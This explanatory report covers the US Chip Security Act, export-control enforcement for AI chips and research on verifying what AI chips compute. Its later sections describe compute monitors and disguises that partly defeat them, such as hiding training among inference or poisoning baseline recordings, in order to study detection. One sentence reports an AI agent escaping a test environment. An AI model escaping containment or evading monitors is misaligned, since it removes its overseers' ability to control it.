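The Act identifies chips by their codes on the Commerce Department's export control list. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The June amendment also covers related codes and "functionally equivalent" products. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data center products.

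The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. A server already in a Malaysian data center when the rule took effect would need no new mechanism until somebody sold or moved it. This matters because a smuggler who already has thousands of H100s abroad would not plan to apply for permission to move them.

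Under another clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The clause seems to address the fear of remote shutdown that China's internet regulator raised with Nvidia. But it doesn't ban these features, and Commerce might still have the power to require them under other export laws. The July draft contained a similar clause about mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for a mechanism that adds some risk.

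Ruling out hardware changes makes the Act cheaper and faster to carry out. It also means signal-delay checks would depend on the cryptographic keys in existing chips, which a skilled owner might extract.

### Who would have to report a missing chip

The May 2025 bill put the reporting duty on anyone licensed or otherwise authorized to export a covered chip. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly after obtaining credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. An exporter who lost track of a shipment and asked no questions might never obtain such information, and so would not have to report anything.

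The committee text was stricter in this respect. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that never responds would then have to be reported to BIS. If Commerce had required signal-delay checks of the servers that Company-1 kept boxed in warehouses, their failure to respond would have been reportable without proof that they had gone to China.

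The June amendment says the final rule "may" include this reporting duty, whereas the committee text says "includes". Without mandatory reporting, a data center could run the checks, see a chip stop responding and have no new obligation to tell the government. The amendment also leaves open who would have to report, and Commerce would seek public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover.

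The later versions also cover fewer kinds of diversion. The original reporting duty applied if a chip reached a user other than the one on the license, even in the licensed country. The committee text and the amendment cover only chips that have illegally gone to a "destination of concern", which the amendment defines as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. A chip that moved without permission from a Malaysian cloud company to a front company in Thailand would not be covered unless Commerce had added Thailand.

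### Studies and deadlines

Under the June amendment, Commerce would start by studying which mechanisms are feasible, what they cost and how well they would expose smuggling. It would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the measure on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would fall in late July, late September and the end of December 2027.

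The first rule could use only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Nvidia's release of location software makes it much easier to argue that signal-delay checks qualify. Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint probably would not qualify.

Commerce would then study possible improvements within two years of enactment and repeat the study annually for three more years. After completing a study, it could take up to two years to require an improvement, so the first improvements might not become mandatory until the end of 2030. Rehman considers these timeframes far too long, given the speed of AI development, and blames industry pressure. Commerce could act before these deadlines, however.

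The studies would also cover fewer subjects. The original bill would have directed Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip has been computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The July draft struck both. The June amendment retains a study of ways to prevent tampering, plus any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. Commerce could still study workload verification under that last category, but it would no longer be directed to.

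The most useful power in the Act may be Commerce's option to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The power would also let Commerce require information from people involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The July draft would have let it require that information only from holders of export authorizations. BIS has no such record now, and both signal-delay checks and random recalls would need one. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty.

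The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version would cost $12 million over 2026–2031, to cover the equivalent of ten full-time BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That budget would not cover many extra inspections or hundreds of landmark servers, which alone could cost $12 million a year. Exporters and data centers would therefore presumably bear most of the cost of the checks.

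### The committee vote and the defense bill

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in a unanimous recorded vote. The congressional action listed on the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* says the committee ordered the bill reported "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0". Some accounts describe a voice vote instead, and the committee's own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no count. The tracker lists no later action on the stand-alone bill.

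In August 2025 Huizenga had prepared a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), that would have added the Act to a defense bill. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to it. The Chip Security Act did not become law in 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress also dropped another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defense package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

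The 2026 attempt got considerably further. Huizenga offered the June amendment for the House defense bill, which the House passed on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes mid-July reports that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

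A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy objected that such measures would arbitrarily damage global supply chains. Opposition also came from within the United States. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defense bill without measures that could harm the American AI chip industry.

The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so negotiators needed its chairman, Tim Scott, to agree. On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Scott agreed to attach the three bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that this was the first time he had signaled support for them. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval.

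In the first week of December, the Chip Security Act was part of a political agreement but not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the defense package, and the president had to sign it. Negotiators had not released the final text, which they expected to publish within days, so the wording could differ from Huizenga's June amendment. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the final text still allows a choice of methods.

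The odds of passage looked good. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have no choice but to bargain. But the GAIN AI Act was removed the year before, so a deal is not certain. The House-passed defense bill also contains the SAVE America Act, an unrelated measure on voter eligibility that could complicate agreement on the whole bill.

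### Would location checks allow more exports?

Huizenga and the other sponsors present the Act as helping American exporters as well as controlling them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) states that better detection of smuggling could make export controls more flexible and allow more countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The reasoning is plausible. If BIS refuses a license to a Malaysian company mainly because it can't tell where the chips will end up, a reliable way to check would remove much of its reason for refusing.

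None of the texts guarantees that exchange. The July draft suggested faster license processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. Under the June amendment, Commerce would include any recommendations for looser controls in its reports to Congress, but it could decide to recommend none. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee version to increase the number of licenses that BIS denies. More denials at first wouldn't rule out looser rules later, but the claim about larger exports depends on how a future administration would use the information.

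Members of the Foreign Affairs Committee emphasized security more than sales. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry, which may explain some of the changes since 2025. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill would implement location verification, which the committee text permits but doesn't require.

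Other supporters have described the Act in similarly strong terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". FDD Action's summary says that chipmakers would have to implement technical security measures. Either description could prove right if Commerce chose signal-delay checks for every exporter, but the Act could also lead to audit reports instead of a tag on every chip.

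The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It was reasonable to call location checks untested at national scale, despite the H100 prototype, but "infeasible" is harder to defend because the bill also accepts audits and inventories, which companies have carried out for decades. The association could answer that Commerce chooses the method, so a company might still face the most demanding one.

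Foster, a physicist before entering Congress, disputes the claim that the bill's technical requirements are infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review, in a report published on November 12, 2026, that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him from that report as saying the representatives "never put anything in writing", but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

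This is one lawmaker's account of private conversations, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. But it is believable because Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks after the magazine's report. MIT Technology Review described the signal-delay option as the bill's toughest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That option is also the closest to what Nvidia has already built. The remaining dispute is more about reliability, cost and who controls the data than about whether a chip can answer a timed message.

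Some of the bill's corporate supporters sell tracking technology and would gain customers from a mandate, so their confidence that the technology works deserves the same caution as the chip industry's doubts. Independent tests in data centers would be better evidence than either, and the study that Commerce would have to complete within 210 days could include them.

The June amendment would also let Commerce waive any of the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would make it hard for Commerce to grant a waiver just because a company complained about costs. The waiver is meant to address the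 risk that buyers will turn to Huawei or another supplier whose chips aren't monitored.

### Chips the Act would leave out

Even a fairly weak version of the Act could help export enforcement. It would give BIS more regular information about chips after the first sale, when American paperwork usually ends. If Commerce also built the registry, officials could estimate by subtraction how many chips had gone missing in each country.

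The Act would do much less to fulfill the older hope for compute governance, which was that a government could know who was assembling enough hardware to train the most capable AI systems. The June amendment exempts chips inside the United States, which has most of the sites in Epoch AI's database of large data centers, including Colossus 2. An American company could therefore train the world's largest model domestically without producing any location records under the Act.

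The Act also would not cover chips from foreign suppliers that fall outside American export law, such as Huawei's at Horinger. Its coverage therefore depends on foreign buyers continuing to want American technology.

Even covered chips could pass every location check while a company such as Tencent used them remotely. Under the June amendment, Commerce's first study would consider whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Negotiators have addressed remote access separately, through BIS's November rule, the Remote Access Security Act and, according to Faisal, language in the AI Overwatch Act.

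### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead reward people who report export violations with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, sponsor the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum for $510 million of illegally exported servers would exceed $1 billion. An informant's reward from a fine that size would be about $100 million to $300 million. BIS often settles for much less than the maximum, and a front company may have no money left to pay, but even 10% of a $10 million fine would be $1 million.

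An informant could also give BIS information that a location check can't provide. A warehouse worker might know that the servers on the shelves are dummies, and an accountant might know which Chinese company is paying a Malaysian tenant's bills. Their tips wouldn't require the chips to have power, an internet connection or an uncompromised key. The approach works only if someone other than the organizers knows about the scheme and is willing to risk reporting it, so it is better suited to large smuggling networks than to a few trusted people moving a small number of chips.

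The two bills would work well together. If a chip stopped responding, BIS would have reason to ask questions, and someone at the data center could earn a reward for answering them.

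## Checking what the chips compute

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still be training a model that the rules forbid. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware, and Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that they differ at most in their code and data. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if they run longer and in a different configuration. Governments responded by letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how countries used their centrifuges. Shavit proposed an equivalent for AI chips, and later researchers have mostly built on that design.

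The design assumes that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The rules could limit a model's total training compute, ban certain training data or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Each chip in a large training run holds a slice of the model's weights and updates that slice after every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware would stop the work at random moments, copy the slice to the owner's storage and compute a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if the data changes even slightly. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule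 could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

The developer would keep a training transcript containing the run's settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at various stages. For every snapshot an inspector finds, the developer would have to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. Shavit thinks it is probably very hard to invent a different, innocent-looking run that ends in the same place, because each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers. An inspector can use a genuine transcript to work out what data the developer used and how much compute the run took.

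Inspectors still have to establish that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they would pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier one in each pair and check whether the result is close to the later one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating 1% would take 1,000 H100s about a month. The inspectors would do this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from the internet, so that the developer's data and weights can't leak. Until then, they would hold only hashes of the transcript, which prevent the developer from rewriting it later.

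None of this works if the developer has chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore wanted a group of governments to track every advanced chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who owns each one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or better, so counting them accurately at the factory looked feasible.

Inspecting a single chip would be fairly simple. The inspector would compare its serial number with the directory, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their buildings could ship the server to a neutral site.

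### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. If a share f of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, inspecting n random chips finds at least one of those chips with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the run used 1% of the owner's chips, such as 10,000 of a million H100s, 300 inspections give about a 95% chance of finding one. If it used 1,000 of the million, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

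Shavit's own calculation allows for chips that took part but did not save a snapshot. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them would save at least one in 30 days, so the 300 inspections would succeed about 94% of the time instead. The calculation also counts repeated rounds of inspection during a long run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For the same owner, it would take about 24,300 inspections a year to have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

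A snapshot from before the run passed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. To enforce the limit strictly, inspectors have to look for runs half that size, which takes roughly twice as many inspections.

Shavit estimated that catching every run of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, and the number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock. The stock is already equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's ownership data.

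### What the sampling takes for granted

The 95% figure holds only if the directory is complete. If the 10,000 chips are missing from it, no number of inspections will find them. BIS doesn't keep such a directory, even for exported chips. Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves and confirm that each one is real, since the Super Micro case involved dummy servers.

Any change to the logs must leave a trace. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. This seems reasonable for crude attacks, but nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably spot a careful attack by a government laboratory.

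The weakest part is the transcript. Shavit adapted the re-running test from "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to get around it. Shavit needs a stronger version, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. One remedy is to make developers register a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. But it isn't obvious how to do that for reinforcement learning, where the model may generate its training data as it goes. Shavit left a provably secure test to future research.

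Snapshots also slow training, because the chips in a run work in step and may all have to wait while one saves its weights. With 32,500 chips each taking a snapshot every ten days, a snapshot would interrupt the run about every 27 seconds. If each pause lasted one second, the run would lose nearly 4% of its time.

Shavit concedes other limits. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Because a run could use these chips or consumer graphics cards, nobody can promise to detect runs below a certain size. The design doesn't cover small training runs, and it can't stop people from copying a forbidden model once it exists. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing unrelated work such as climate modeling. Some chips would therefore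 have to be exempt, and the guarantee would apply only to chips that their owners let inspectors monitor.

### Six layers of verification

In 2025, Baker and colleagues separated two questions: whether declared work happened as the developer described it, and whether any undeclared work took place, on known chips or hidden ones. Instead of a single design, they proposed six largely independent layers of checks. A full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a failure in one would not necessarily make verification fail.

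| Layer | Does it work with existing chips? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Partly; insecure chips may need replacing | Governments may not trust the supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Yes, as an add-on, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip | Reconstructing the work from the traffic |
| Sensors such as power meters | Yes, as an add-on | Needs trusted clusters for analysis, and protection against tampering |
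| Whistleblower programs | Yes | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Accomplices may lie without being noticed |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other governments can't easily check the findings |

Built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust a chip that a rival's company may have designed. Taps and sensors avoid this problem and the need to replace millions of chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expected that cheaters could get around all the technical layers until research and infrastructure had progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

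Researchers call many of these technical tools hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features in a chip, or devices attached to it, that report on how the owner uses it or limit that use. Shavit's logging firmware would be one. Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity and attest to the software they run, which is part of what the logging requires. They would still need firmware that can interrupt a job, find the weights in memory and save a snapshot, along with stronger protection against owners who open the case.

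In a 2025 report, Scher and Thiergart also judged many of the ideal technical solutions not yet feasible, but stressed that physical access can often replace them. If the owner's government lets inspectors into a data center, they can walk around and unplug cables, so they don't need chips with a verifiable record of past use.

### Telling training from other work

In 2026, researchers built working versions of some of the monitors in these plans. Most of these monitors try to determine whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, which is a narrower question than Shavit's. Answering it would be enough to check a claim that a registered data center had spent 90 days only answering users' questions.

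In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings once a second while running 162 kinds of work on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200. A program that learned from these examples distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting the readings didn't measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed monitoring method that they cite makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

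They then spent five rounds trying to fool their own program, using 20 families of tricks such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. When a family of tricks was new to it, the program was right 92% of the time on average. Against the hardest disguises, accuracy was between 43% and 87%. The program also transferred poorly from consumer cards to data-center chips, but much better between different data-center chips.

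With a false alarm rate of about 3%, an inspector would wrongly flag around 3,000 of 100,000 chips that were only serving users. But a large training run uses thousands of chips in sync, so the inspector could ignore scattered alarms and look for groups of flagged chips.

These results hold only if the owner can't switch off the readings or replace them with fake ones. A cloud company that controls its machines can usually trust the readings when it monitors a customer, so the method could help with the customer checks that the 2026 remote access rule requires. But an owner that controls all of its own software could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari write that such owners' chips would need tamper-proof hardware, which existing chips don't have.

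An inspector can measure a chip's electric current from outside instead of relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, their program sorted the work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights, which occurs because memory speed limits that step.

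Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth uses LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, and mixes those updates in with ordinary inference. The program caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule that looks for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. The four methods slowed training by 28% to 69%.

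Both programs learned from examples of training, so an owner might beat them with a new trick. Scher and Thiergart had suggested recording what permitted work looks like and investigating anything that differs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200. On the test day, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

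The monitor's weakness is that the inspector has to record permitted work on the owner's chips. Kimpson found that an owner could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training by slipping about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of recordings. The monitor then raised no alarms on permitted work and still caught ordinary, undisguised training, so neither test would show the inspector that anything was wrong. Kimpson used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and didn't test an owner who adjusts a disguise in response to the monitor.

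A probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single meter on a building's power supply could detect. Power use rises and falls about once a second during a training run. The timing of this cycle drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the researchers tracked it with a method from sonar. In five-minute recordings from a meter that takes only two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

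Only one of eight disguises worked well against the tracker. An owner could hide up to 73% of the five-minute recordings by drastically varying the amount of work in each training step, though the tracker still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this irregular training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If a frontier model needed the same proportion of extra compute, a 90-day run would take about six to eleven months on the same chips.

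That would be a strong deterrent, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so all their power data came from a computer model. They also warn that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. Ansari similarly says that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as molecular simulation.

Some evidence comes from working machines. Ansari reports that programs that learned from datasets such as one recorded on MIT's Supercloud system could recognize training with 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. In neither case was anyone trying to hide a training run. As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have tested these monitors against a disguised training run in a working AI data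 center.

### Matching the records to the work

When the rules allow some training runs and forbid others, knowing that chips are training a model doesn't help much. To tell whether a run is allowed, inspectors have to check the developer's records against what the chips computed, as in Shavit's design.

Repeating a calculation on an AI chip often gives slightly different numbers, because chips round off and the order of the additions can change. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that an inspector can still reproduce a model's output exactly, without slowing the original work, if the company records details such as the type of chip and the exact weights. This works for Nvidia systems that avoid one class of operations whose order isn't fixed. If a company said its chips had spent the summer answering questions, an inspector could recompute a random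 sample of the answers. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough, however large the company.

A successful match would show that the sampled answers were real, but not that the chips had done nothing else. The inspector would also have to estimate how much computing all the answers required and compare that with the chips' capacity. The method covers only inference, so it doesn't solve the problem of forged training transcripts.

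Another design relies on monitoring a data center's external connections. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspector records a hash and the time of all data sent over those connections. The company must later show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic. The inspector doesn't need to read the data when it passes, and the design doesn't depend on a processor that both sides trust. But somebody could still carry data in or out on a hard drive, as the engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases did, so inspectors would also have to check what people carry through the doors.

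### Rules that would need these checks

No law or international agreement in force appears to require a developer to prove what its chips computed. The EU relies on the developer's own estimate, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act doesn't even direct the Commerce Department to study such checks.

AI companies have begun to propose limits that would need proof of what their chips compute. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal contains no way to verify compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal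 doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a company didn't comply. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's scores. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that the usual score isn't comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and companies could presumably also agree to score whole passages of text.

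An auditor could measure a finished model's perplexity without knowing how much compute went into it, but could not test a model whose existence was secret. A perplexity limit would therefore still need some check on what else a company's chips had been doing. Verifying a pause would require the same kind of check. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped a test environment, and workload verification would let a company prove a statement like that to its competitors.

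In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) extends this argument to nearly all plans for slowing AI development, because a company could move forbidden work to unmonitored compute. Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to check the reports.

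Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a scheme in which a company would log the chip-hours behind all its work, with details such as the type of chip, the model and the purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable normally takes 66% of a company's compute, but 20% during a slowdown. They argue that the basic version wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

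If that error is a share of total compute, the audit could easily confirm a drop from 66% to 20% but could not rule out a single forbidden run. A company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks.

### Missing demand or immature technology

Supporters can argue that these tools are missing mainly because nobody has asked for them. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments took about 117 chip-hours, which would cost less than $250 at $2 an hour. Kimpson's experiments, and Gargiulo and Kulp's, used a single H200 at the engineering company Amodo Design. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the field as a small group of engineers. If a handful of people can get this far with so little equipment, a government program with thousands of chips and a willing data center could probably get much further. Nvidia's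 location software is an encouraging precedent, since the company made it compulsory for some customers only after Congress took up the subject.

The other view is that the hardest technical problems would remain unsolved even if governments committed to verification tomorrow. Shavit identified forged transcripts as an open problem in 2023, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as one in 2025. Tamper-proof enclosures and chips that rival governments both trust will take years to design and test against break-ins, and more money can only partly shorten that time. The 2026 monitors are still new, and each study found either a disguise that partly worked or a way to blind the monitor.

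Lack of demand explains the absence of pilots better than immature technology does, since a cooperative company could already put meters and probes in one of its own data centers and let outsiders try to hide training from the instruments. But no government could rely on these tools against a determined rival, mainly because they are immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. With better tools, the data centers could reopen for permitted work.

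Waiting also makes verification harder, because a feature that has to be built into a chip helps only with chips made after it is introduced. When Shavit worried about older hardware in 2023, there were hundreds of thousands of such chips. There are now many millions, and inspectors would have to monitor them with add-on devices, exempt them or wait for them to wear out.
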